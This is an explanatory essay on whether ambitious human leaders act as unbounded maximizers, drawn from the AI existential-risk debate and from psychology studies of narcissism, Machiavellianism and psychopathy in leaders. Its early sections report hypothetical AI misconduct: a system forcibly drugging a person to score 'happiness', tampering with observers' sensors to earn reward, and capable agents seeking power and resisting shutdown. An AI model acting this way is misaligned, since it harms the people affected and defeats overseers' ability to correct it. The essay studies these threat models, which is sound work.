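# Whether power-seeking human leaders behave as unbounded maximizers

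## What is the dispute about?

The question of whether power-seeking human leaders behave as unbounded maximizers comes from the debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. An unbounded maximizer always prefers more of one thing, however much it already has, and picks whichever available action yields the most of it. Some arguments for this risk depend on future AI systems being roughly this kind of agent. Critics object that humans are capable and pursue goals, yet do not act this way. One reply is that the critics have looked at the wrong humans, because the people who reach the top of governments and companies want power far more than other people do.

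### The argument for catastrophe

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") in order to list the gaps in it. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The part of the argument relevant here has four steps.

1. People build a highly capable agent with a slightly wrong objective. Either they specify the objective badly, or training leaves the agent with a goal close to the intended one but not identical to it.
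2. The agent optimizes hard. It searches widely for actions that serve its objective and takes the best one it finds, however strange.
3. The result departs from what anyone wanted, because the objective matched people's wishes only under ordinary conditions.
4. If the agent is capable enough, nobody can stop it or undo the result, and the outcome is a catastrophe.

The argument that hard optimization leads to an unwanted result relies on Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once someone pursues the measure hard. For example, a call centre might count how many calls each employee finishes. At first the count is a fair guide to how many customers got help. Then the manager ties pay to it, and the staff learn to hang up on difficult callers, which raises the count even though customers get worse help.

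AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the machine version of the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. In his example, a programmer gives a system the harmless-sounding objective that it is good if a certain human is happy. A system that searches for whatever action scores best will try to make that human's happiness as probable as possible, and forcibly drugging the human scores very well. Similarly, a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models, which he thinks get their abilities mainly by imitating people.

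Much depends on what "slightly" means. Grace points out that humans already differ in their values, so an AI system whose values fell somewhere in the human range might be no worse a guardian of the future than some other person. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that an error does little damage if it stays small in every situation. They worry about an objective that is nearly right in familiar situations but hugely wrong in a few unfamiliar ones. For example, an AI system might be rewarded when human observers judge that all is well. That is ordinarily sensible, but the system would earn the same reward by tampering with the observers' sensors, and a thorough search for high-scoring actions would be likely to find that option. This is extremal Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which a measure stops tracking the goal at extreme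 values that nobody has observed before.

The last step concerns power, which means control over people or resources that helps its holder achieve many different ends. The treasurer of a sports club has a little power, because whoever signs the cheques can push for a new pitch, lower fees or a better summer party. Members who care about any of these therefore have a reason to want the job. Agents with very odd goals also have a reason to want power. In Grace's example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but if energy runs short, each needs the other's supply.

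### Grace's pseudo-agents

People's ordinary behaviour counts against this view. To illustrate what an agent is, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes someone who wants to travel to New York and so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. This traveller plans competently toward a goal, but it would not cross her mind to buy the airline to make sure of her seat.

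*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two camps. One expects, on theoretical grounds, that powerful AI will be ruthless and power-seeking, while the other points to humans and language models that plainly are not. Byrnes belongs to the first camp, but he says it faces "a real question" about what in human brains lets people behave otherwise. He finds the usual explanations unsatisfying, including the one that humans are merely not clever enough.

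Grace argues that "goal-directed" has more than one meaning. In the strict sense, a goal-directed agent maximizes utility, which means it always does whatever scores highest by one consistent evaluation of outcomes (the next section gives the formal version). Such an agent has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. Other systems push toward particular goals without maximizing utility, and Grace calls these pseudo-agents. They tend to bring about some outcome in many circumstances but don't take every effective opportunity to do so. Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical thing can carry out, so every real agent, including every person, is a pseudo-agent to some extent.

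That makes it a matter of degree, and Grace describes a rough spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and then one that also operates the windows. Far toward the other end is a system that, to keep a room at 68 degrees, upgrades the house, buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire. Grace places what she calls weak pseudo-agents near the thermostat end, such as a household robot that runs on an enormous list of reflexes like "if in the hallway, move north". The robot might tidy a house very reliably, but it would never look for a strange new way to do it, and nothing in it would push it to tidy more consistently. She adds that buyers may well prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success by unforeseen means.

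Grace suspects that people are not very far along the spectrum from less to more agency, but she writes that they "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". She also doubts that a single spectrum captures all the differences. Her account shows that a critic and a defender can agree that humans pursue goals and still disagree completely about whether humans would take over the world to achieve those goals.

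Grace next applies the whole argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and could achieve almost all of their goals more easily with more resources. By the same reasoning, they should eventually take control of the future from humans. They do cause real trouble, but people do not generally see it as a threat to human survival. So there must be some difference between the two cases. Grace suggests that the humans who make up corporations may be able to restrain them somewhat, or that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough. She says the argument about AI has to mention whichever difference is responsible.

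*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* gives another reason firms seldom push a crude measure to its extreme. A company that optimizes for revenue growth alone is more likely to go bankrupt than one that optimizes for sustainable growth. But this check works only where success depends on real results. An organization that depends on politicians who look only at easily measured numbers can benefit from chasing those numbers. A ruler who controls the statistics might also benefit from chasing them for a long time.

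### The replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein reply that the argument does not require strict maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, however it works internally. They agree with Grace that such a system need not be dangerous if the objective is easy, such as driving a car from one place to another. But if the objective is one that all of humanity together cannot currently achieve, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find routes that no human has found. Jenner and Treutlein expect most of those routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They think safe routes should exist too, but that nobody yet knows how to make a system keep to them. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require utility maximization either, only systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand how power over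 people would affect those plans.

This reply has some force. If Jenner and Treutlein are right, showing that no human being maximizes anything would not show that AI is safe. It would remove one argument for the danger, which is that capable agents push a single objective to its extreme simply because they are capable. But the reply is weak in one respect, because they admit to judging by intuition how difficult an objective has to be before power-seeking becomes the natural way to achieve it.

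Jenner and Treutlein say that a firm has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it contains relatively few people, their values only partly agree, and they are hard to coordinate. Carlsmith similarly says that human abilities constrain human organizations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a corporation with no humans in it. Most of these obstacles would stop a firm however much power its directors wanted. They are mostly external limits, which other people, institutions or scarce resources impose and which would disappear without them. An internal limit comes from an agent's own wants, attention or planning. The good behaviour of firms is weak evidence about internal limits, because competitors, courts and employees usually step in before any such limits could be observed.

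Firms are also an easier test than governments. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and they hold nuclear arsenals that they would never let a company own. Past governments have gathered enormous power over their populations and used it disastrously. Grace's side can still say that no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. But anyone who wants reassurance from the record of large human organizations has to include the worst governments, several of which were led by one man.

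### The wrong sample

The traveller to New York is typical of people in general, but not of those who hold power. Ambition is a lasting tendency to seek higher position or influence, measured relative to other people. Most workplaces have someone who applies for every promotion, while most of her colleagues are content not to compete. Competition for high office repeatedly selects for ambition. A politician who hopes to lead a country may have to give up decades of free time and beat equally determined rivals at each level, while people who would rather be at home drop out along the way. The eventual winner should be very unusual, so we can infer little about what that person would do from the fact that ordinary people do not try to seize everything.

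Byrnes's own explanation of why humans are mild leaves room for this rejoinder. He thinks most people act largely on a built-in reward for having others' approval, or imagining that they have it. But he allows that sociopaths can be somewhat closer, in certain ways, to the ruthless planner of the theory, and so can unusually "agentic" people, who tend to go after what they want by unconventional means.

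Psychologists describe part of this using the term dark triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The definitions below follow *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020).

- **Narcissism** is an inflated sense of one's own importance together with an excessive need for admiration. A guest who steers every conversation at dinner back to his own achievements, and sulks when the table moves on, is showing some of it.
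- **Machiavellianism** is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own advantage, with little regard for morality and a strong pull toward power or wealth. An employee shows it when she befriends a rival, learns of his mistake and saves it for the week in which the boss chooses a deputy.
- **Psychopathy** combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Someone who borrows a friend's car, wrecks it on a dare and feels nothing about it except annoyance at the fuss is a mild case.

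All three traits vary by degree across the whole population, and labels such as "psychopath" mark a fairly arbitrary point on a scale, as *What is malevolence?* explains. Althaus and Baumann claim that people with strongly elevated traits often rise to power, naming Hitler, Mao and Stalin among others. They also suggest that such people might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. A later section covers the evidence. Althaus and Baumann were concerned with the harm such people do, but a leader can do immense harm without maximizing anything.

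Descriptions of selfish or ambitious people are easy to mistake for descriptions of unbounded maximizers, the kind of agent in the argument for catastrophe. Effective Thesis' *risks from malevolent actors* quotes a proposed definition of what the dark traits have in common: "the general tendency to maximise one's individual utility", with disregard for the harm to others. In context, this describes people who put their own interests ahead of everyone else's, and it leaves open whether those interests have a limit. Ambition leaves the same question open. Someone who wants power more than 999 in every thousand people do may still want only a limited amount of it.

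Some of these traits do not fit a single-minded pursuit of power. *What is malevolence?* notes that callousness tends to go together with recklessness and a lack of long-term goals, neither of which helps a person win or keep office. Narcissists need other people to admire them. The same work warns that not all people high in these traits privately see themselves as maximizing their own power; many believe they are saving the world, and some have sincere moral convictions.

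Even if the rejoinder is right about who gets to the top, it leaves open the main question of whether even these people maximize without limit. Grace mentions in passing two kinds of agent that would have no reason to take control of everything: those whose wants are easily satisfied and those who care only about the near future. Her example is a player in a timed chess game, who should not go off to accumulate resources to invest in better chess. A leader might want power more than anyone else in the country and still resemble either kind. If leaders stop because they have had enough or because their plans reach no further, the objection from human behaviour holds even for the most power-hungry people, but it fails if they stop only when others stop them.

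## What would a leader have to do to count as an unbounded maximizer?

In Grace's strict sense, a goal-directed agent maximizes utility. Almost anyone can count as doing that, including people who want very little, so it is more useful to ask what a leader's utility depends on and whether anything in the leader's own mind would stop the pursuit.

### Expected utility

Expected utility is the average of the values an agent gives to an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, because 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. Expected utility replaces the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. For an action a,

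EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is the probability the agent assigns to s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does a in s.

Nobody can observe these numbers directly, but in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they can be derived from a person's preferences. As Thornley (2023) states the result in *There are no coherence theorems*, we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. A civil servant who might become governor of the capital, the port or the mines can serve as an example.

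- Completeness: she can compare any two prospects. Either she prefers one of them or she is indifferent and would happily let a coin decide.
- Transitivity: if she likes the capital at least as much as the port, and the port at least as much as the mines, then she likes the capital at least as much as the mines.
- Independence: if she prefers the capital to the port, she also prefers a half chance of the capital to a half chance of the port, as long as the other half of both gambles is the same.
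- Continuity: if she ranks the capital above the port and the port above the mines, a high enough chance of the capital makes it worth risking the mines, and a low enough chance does not.

If she meets all four, her choices determine her utilities. We can set the utility of the capital at 1 and the mines at 0. The port's utility is then the chance of getting the capital at which she is indifferent between taking the port for certain and gambling between the capital and the mines. If that chance is 70%, the port has a utility of 0.7. She doesn't have to calculate anything, or even know that she has a utility function. Bales likewise treats the theory as a claim about how agents behave, whatever goes on inside them.

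None of the four conditions requires a leader to want a lot. A retired bus driver with a garden and a weekly card game may prefer his present life to every alternative on offer, and his choices among the alternatives may be consistent. If so, he maximizes expected utility by turning down a seat on the council and keeping the life he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

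Bales shows that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. His preferences look intransitive, but he can still be maximizing utility if he wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. More generally, we can assign a utility above zero to whatever a person actually did and zero to everything else. So the claim that a dictator maximized expected utility, with no restriction on the utility function, would be true however he had behaved.

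### The dispute over coherence arguments

Some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to try to draw a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. These arguments start from the fact that inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to waste resources for no gain. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of someone who prefers city A to B, B to C, and C to A, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Proponents argue that very capable agents will avoid such waste and will therefore behave as expected-utility maximizers. They often add that such agents will probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down. Even on Yudkowsky's account, though, consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants, such as whether it prefers pineapple or mushroom pizza.

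Thornley objects that no theorem shows that breaking one of the four conditions makes an agent worse off. The von Neumann–Morgenstern result doesn't address waste or loss. Defenders of the claim need a further argument called a money pump, which describes a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Thornley thinks the money pump for completeness fails.

Thornley's example is a woman who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it might well not. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so no utility function can represent her preferences. A trader could try to exploit the gap by getting her to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer.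 But her preferences never force her to make either trade. She can also follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Thornley argues that if her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what trades are coming and can plan for them, this rule protects her from every money pump of this kind without making her act against her preferences.

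Bales also rejects the coherence argument, but for different reasons. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an agent will behave, but he finds a gap in the argument for continuity. A president who will pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of assassination, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion, violates continuity. She may spend a lot of money this way, but she is not certain to lose, because each payment makes her a little safer.

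Bales also doubts that capable agents need to protect themselves against money pumps. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent, yet competition has not forced boards to give up voting. People who exploit others usually do it with force, lies or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these.

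Not everyone accepts these criticisms. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and asks for a more compelling case against completeness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the milder view that coherence arguments imply some pressure on advanced AI to consistently favour certain outcomes. Bales comes fairly close to this view, allowing that the danger of exploitation may move AI systems toward maximizing expected utility, though not necessarily very far.

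The dispute over coherence matters little for a study of human leaders, because resolving it would not settle whether a leader ever has enough. The bus driver maximizes expected utility and wants almost nothing. A conqueror, on the other hand, might have no settled preference between his daughter's life and a new province, so that his preferences are incomplete and no utility function fits him. He might still want every province he can get. Bales himself suggests that it may matter more what sort of goals an agent has. He singles out "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods and large areas and are not easily satiated. An example is a utility function that adds one point for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, with no limit on the number of games.

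### Satiable and insatiable wants

Satiation is the point at which having more of something does little or nothing more to satisfy a person's wants. Most households, for example, have little use for a second washing machine. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes some parts of human values as "highly resource-satiable", meaning that limited resources could largely satisfy them. He contrasts these with the values of an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. That AI could always use another galaxy to make more paperclips, while a tiny share of its galaxies would be enough to do humans a great deal of good.

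A goal can cover a huge area and still take few resources to satisfy. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants at least one "cookie", a small object such as a particular data file, in every region of the universe. Similarly, a dictator might want his portrait in every school and have no interest in hanging a second one. He will soon be finished if he means only the schools he already controls, but if he wants his portrait in as many schools as possible, he has a reason to invade his neighbour. *Superintelligence 25*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a similar point that even if each person's needs can be fully met, someone who wants to increase the total across people can always create more people.

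Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think that typical people's desire for power also weakens quickly as they get more of it. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone who valued each extra life equally would have no preference between them. People have special reasons to want control over their own lives, so a better example would compare certain power over a million strangers with a 10% chance of power over ten million. The paper's claim is also about typical people and made without data, and the people who compete for high office may be different.

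### A ruler's gamble

A ruler can want each further gain less than the last and still always want more. Suppose two rulers both maximize expected utility, and each can start a war that gives him a 60% chance of doubling his domain and a 40% chance of losing it all. Call each ruler's present domain 1. The first ruler's utility is linear, meaning that it rises in step with the size of his domain. War gives him an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 and peace gives him 1, so he fights. The second ruler's utility is the square root of his domain. It also rises with every gain, but war gives him an expected utility of only 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. Peace still gives him 1, so he stays at home, and he would fight only if his chance of winning were above about 71%.

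After a victory, the same calculation applies with larger numbers, so the linear ruler accepts the next bet too. His chance of winning ten such wars in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. If he wins them all, he has 1,024 times what he started with; otherwise he has nothing. Out of a thousand such rulers, about six would survive, and a biographer who studied only those six might conclude that boundless appetite leads to success. Philosophers disagree about whether rational people must reason like this. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists unbounded value and aversion to risk among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

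The square-root ruler always wants another province, however many he has. With 10,000 provinces his utility is 100, and one more would still add about 0.005. He stops only if expansion has some downside for him. If the effort and lost sleep of each conquest lower his utility by 0.01, he will stop at about 2,500 provinces, while a linear ruler who gains a full point from each province will carry on forever. A ruler who wants ten provinces and has no use for an eleventh is different from both, because he would not take the eleventh even if it required no effort.

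A leader who refuses a risky war may be cautious, satisfied with the power he has, or both. His response to a safe and easy chance to gain more is better evidence of whether he is satisfied.

A leader may also stop because he is satisficing, which means taking an option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. A king who wants a quiet northern border satisfices if he signs the first treaty that secures it, even if another month of talks would have brought better terms. A leader with a modest standard can still be dangerous, since power can help him meet it and keep meeting it.

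### Why the far end matters

The argument for catastrophe depends on extremal Goodhart, the failure of a measure at extreme values. In an essay on how much human values differ, Carlsmith explains that once a search goes beyond the range where two slightly different utility functions agree, the option that scores highest on the wrong function may be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random.

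For example, a minister might want to make his country richer and judge his progress by steel output. He moves x hundred thousand farm workers into the steel mills. Steel output is 10x, but the true value to the country is 10x − x², because food production falls only slightly when the first workers leave and falls by more with each later group.

| Workers moved (x) | Measure (10x) | True value (10x − x²) |
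|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 150 | −75 |

Up to x = 5, the measure and the true value rise together. If the minister stops there, whether because he is satisfied, bored or out of office, the country gets 25, the best possible result, even though he was using the wrong measure. If he stops at 8, the country is still ahead by 16. But if he pushes on to 15, his steel figures are three times as high as they were at 5 and the true value is −75. The argument therefore depends on a leader who pushes the measure as far as it will go.

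Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight. He says its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the two functions diverge. He also points out that its general form isn't restricted to machines, and borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Two members of a political party might likewise agree about every ordinary decision but want very different countries if either had unlimited power. Carlsmith considers whether people's selfish wants would "saturate", leaving room for their more generous ones, but he calls this a convenient assumption that needs evidence.

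### Five tests

A leader who fully deserved to be called an unbounded maximizer would have to pass five tests.

1. No level counts as enough. However much she has, she still takes more when she can get it. An entrepreneur who sells her company and happily retires fails this test.
2. One goal outranks all others. When the goal conflicts with family, health or principle, the goal wins. A general who turns down a command to look after his sick wife fails.
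3. Distant consequences count. Her time horizon, which is how far into the future consequences still affect her choices, has to be long. A mayor who empties the pension fund to win next month's election fails.
4. She searches for extreme options. It is not enough to pick the best of the three plans her advisers bring her. She has to look for plans that nobody has proposed, as Carlsmith's traveller would if she thought of buying the airline.
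5. Only external limits stop her, never internal ones such as boredom or contentment.

The first two tests are connected. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about people who like to eat meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the country grows richer, cheap meat matters less, until her slight concern for animals is enough to make her discourage factory farms. Similarly, once a leader's main goal is nearly satisfied, minor goals can start to determine what the leader does, so a goal that outranks everything early in a career may not do so by the end.

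For the Goodhart argument to hold, a leader has to pass only the tests of appetite, priority and search, and only in weaker forms. The minister has to keep wanting more steel past the point where it does harm, but his appetite can have a limit. A satisficer with a target of 150 does the same damage as a maximizer who reaches 150. Steel also has to matter more to the minister than food, or the failing harvests would make him turn back. And he has to find options well outside ordinary experience, whether he or an eager subordinate thinks of them.

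A leader doesn't need a long time horizon to count as an unbounded maximizer. A minister who cares only about this year's figures can reach x = 15 by December, and he may get there faster because he ignores next year's famine. A long horizon makes a leader more dangerous because someone with plans for the next forty years has more reason to gather power first and remove anyone who might later interfere.

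The argument holds even if the minister would eventually stop on his own. One who would lose interest at x = 20 will already have ruined the harvest at x = 15. If he has no internal limit, the damage continues until other people stop him.

It can be hard to tell an internal limit from an external one. A president who leaves office because the constitution forbids a third term faces an external limit, while one who leaves because she would rather write novels has an internal one. If a dictator calls off an invasion because he expects his generals to refuse, the decision is his own, but the limit is still external because it would disappear if he expected them to obey. A ruler who holds back because he wants his people to love him has an internal limit, since that desire would restrain him even if nobody could punish him.

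When both kinds of limit are present, as they often are, we can't tell which one made a leader stop. The most useful cases are those where the external limits have weakened, for example after a ruler has closed parliament and jailed his rivals. If he stops when he could easily and safely have taken more, he fails the test of appetite, at least for that kind of gain. If he carries on, that shows he has not had enough yet, but no finite career could prove that he never would.

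## What do measures of ambition and dark traits say about leaders?

The five tests concern what a leader wants at every level of power, including levels no leader has reached. Psychologists usually measure only how one person compares with others on a trait such as narcissism. We can use their studies to estimate whether people with unusual levels of these traits reach powerful positions, and how unusual those people are.

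### How researchers measure the traits

Most studies use questionnaires. People who fill in the Narcissistic Personality Inventory choose between paired statements, such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) gives sample statements from scales for the other two dark traits, including "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there" for Machiavellianism and "I can remain calm in situations that would make many other people panic" for psychopathy. The wish for power is usually one part of a broader scale, as in the narcissism inventory, which has items on leadership and dominance.

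Heads of government and chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, so researchers usually have to judge them from outside. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) describes studies that scored chief executives' narcissism by the size of their photograph in the annual report, or by their pay relative to that of the next-best-paid executive. In other studies, students read a short biography of an executive and rated his narcissism. Grijalva and colleagues warn that researchers who devise their own measures of both narcissism and success may unintentionally bias the results toward what they expect.

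Expert ratings of politicians raise a similar problem, because a scholar who rates a dictator's psychopathy already knows about his prisons. If the scholar gave him a high rating because of the prisons, the rating cannot explain why he built them.

A high score shows where someone ranks among other people. One commercial narcissism scale has 14 true-or-false statements, including "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again". Grijalva and colleagues give details for six samples of American employees, in which the average score was between about 7 and 8, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.6. A score of 13 is very high, about two standard deviations above average. But the maximum is 14, and both a man who would be delighted to run a large hospital and a man who wants to run the world could reach it.

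A trait score is also an average over situations. A surgeon who gives orders all day may let her sister make every decision about their parents' care, and her score combines the two. A utility function ranks every possible outcome against every other. To know whether the surgeon values power above everything else, we would have to know what she would give up for it, and we couldn't learn that from her agreement with statements about dominance, even if she agreed with all of them.

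Studies of how leaders behave also have weaknesses. *The Bad, The Very Bad, and the Ugly*, a review of 493 studies of harmful leadership published between 2000 and 2024, found that most researchers measure such behaviour by asking employees how they see their bosses. Many also use a leader's traits as a stand-in for behaviour, although a callous manager may avoid acting callously at work. The review also notes that critics think the Narcissistic Personality Inventory mainly measures the healthier side of narcissism, such as self-confidence. If they are right, some leaders classed as narcissists may simply be confident.

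### Who becomes a leader

Grijalva and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis that separated leader emergence (coming to be seen as a leader) from being good at the job. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism had a correlation of 0.12 with emergence, or 0.16 after a correction for imprecise measurement. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. At 0.16, differences in narcissism account for less than 3% of the differences in who emerges as a leader.

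Twelve of the 18 samples consisted of undergraduates. In a typical study, such as those in *Leader emergence*, four people discuss a problem without an appointed leader, and the researchers then determine who took charge. Taking charge of such a group is very different from winning control of a party. Among working adults the corrected correlation was 0.12. The correlation was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known him for longer, although the margins of error overlap. A drop would make sense, because narcissists tend to make a good first impression that fades. In one study that Grijalva and colleagues cite, members of discussion groups found the narcissists confident and entertaining at first, but hostile, arrogant and cold some weeks later.

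Narcissists also tend to be extraverted, and extraverts often become leaders. Narcissism correlated 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlated 0.33 with emerging as a leader. When Grijalva and colleagues included both traits in the same analysis, the effect of narcissism fell from 0.16 to −0.03. Among equally extraverted people, then, the more narcissistic ones were no more likely to emerge as leaders.

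In two of the three studies in *Leader emergence*, however, the part of narcissism concerned with power still predicted who emerged as a leader after the researchers controlled for extraversion and the other main personality traits. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* analysed nine traits together and found that only extraversion, openness to new experience and dominance predicted who was a leader. Wanting to be in charge may therefore help people rise even if vanity does not. This gives some support to the view that leaders want power more than other people do, but neither paper measured how much power would satisfy them.

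Once in the job, narcissists were about as effective as other leaders, with a corrected correlation between narcissism and effectiveness of 0.03 across 32 samples. The correlation rose to 0.29 when leaders rated themselves. Grijalva and colleagues also tested for a curved relationship in supervisors' ratings of 1,713 employees from six samples, and found that people with moderate narcissism did best on average. The curve was statistically significant in only two of the six samples, and on average it explained less than half of one percent of the differences in effectiveness. If the curve is real, it is weak evidence against the idea that more narcissism always makes a stronger leader.

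Psychopathy is less strongly linked to leadership than its reputation suggests. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 studies in response to headlines claiming that one chief executive in five is a psychopath. In a 2018 Iowa State University announcement, Credé said that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that there was no evidence of psychopaths filling every executive suite. The link depends on what counts as leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention* reports that Landay and colleagues found a link with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with peers' ratings of informal leadership.

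The link between psychopathic tendencies and leadership also differs by gender. Landay and Harms wrote in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that men with these tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were less likely to get good ratings as leaders. Whether the tendencies help someone therefore depends partly on what other people will tolerate.

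Psychopathy scores combine several traits, so boldness raises a person's total even if they care about others. These traits are not equally related to holding leadership positions. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people in the community, the number of leadership positions held had a correlation of 0.13 with the total score, 0.15 with fearless dominance (roughly boldness), and 0.05 with coldheartedness. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* found that subordinates who saw their managers as bold tended to describe them as less abusive, while those who saw them as mean or impulsive tended to describe them as more abusive.

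In *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits*, leaders were on average less Machiavellian than other people, even though Machiavellians' supposed skill at scheming should help them rise. O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to do their jobs worse. People high in either trait, or in narcissism, were more likely to harm their workplace, for example by stealing or bullying. Together, the three traits explained a moderate share of the differences in harmful behaviour but very little of the differences in job performance.

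One reason may be that people who want to manipulate others are not always able to. Colleagues notice when someone has cheated them, and they stop cooperating. O'Boyle and colleagues report that Machiavellians do relatively well in loosely organized workplaces and less well in more structured ones. If the same is true in politics, a state with weak courts and no settled rules for promotion would suit them better than an established company.

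The news site PsyPost describes two more recent meta-analyses with larger or newer samples. One, on psychopathy at work, covered 49,350 people in results published from 2008 to 2024 and again found worse task performance among people with stronger psychopathic traits. The other, by Marbut and colleagues, examined Machiavellianism and leadership in 510,925 participants, with 15 outcomes ranging from leadership style and effectiveness to followers' well-being. Outcomes like these can show how Machiavellian leaders affect the people who work for them, but not whether those leaders want more powerful positions.

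Most of this research measures personality and leadership at about the same time, so it can't rule out that power changes people. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They contacted people who had completed personality tests as students at American universities about 14 years earlier, to find out how much power they had at work. Disagreeableness overlaps with much of the dark triad, including coldness, selfishness and a readiness to deceive, but the two are not the same.

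In the first study, of 457 people, disagreeableness had a standardized effect of 0.045 on later power, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second, of 214 people, the effect was 0.020. Extraversion had an effect of about 0.25 in both. Anderson and colleagues checked whether disagreeable people did better in companies with a combative culture and found no sign that they did.

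The second study also offers an explanation. Coworkers rated disagreeable people as more intimidating, which went with having more power, but also as less generous and helpful, which went with having less. The two effects were about the same size and cancelled out.

These results show that nasty people reach powerful positions about as often as nice ones, so we can't assume that organizations filter them out. The participants were also Americans from selective universities, mostly about halfway through their careers. Anderson noted that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, though he expected politicians to need allies too (Medical Xpress, 2020).

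### From a weak correlation to the people at the top

Weak correlations can matter more when very few people become leaders. Suppose we scored everyone in a country on how far they rise, and the top 1% became leaders. If the scores follow a bell curve, leaders' scores average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this figure by the correlation between a trait and the scores gives leaders' average distance above the mean on that trait. For narcissism, the correlation is 0.16, so leaders would average about 0.43 standard deviations above the mean.

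| Correlation between trait and rising | Leaders' average, in standard deviations above the mean | Percentile of that average | Share of leaders who are in the top 1% on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 57th | 1.6% |
| 0.16 | 0.43 | 67th | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 75th | 4.4% |

Grijalva and colleagues found an uncorrected correlation of 0.07 between narcissism and leadership emergence when raters had known someone for a week or more. Anderson and colleagues found an effect of roughly 0.25 for extraversion. If the correlation between narcissism and emergence were 0.16, the average leader would be more narcissistic than about two people in three. The most narcissistic 1% of the population would be nearly three times as common among leaders as among everyone else, but more than 97% of leaders would come from outside that group.

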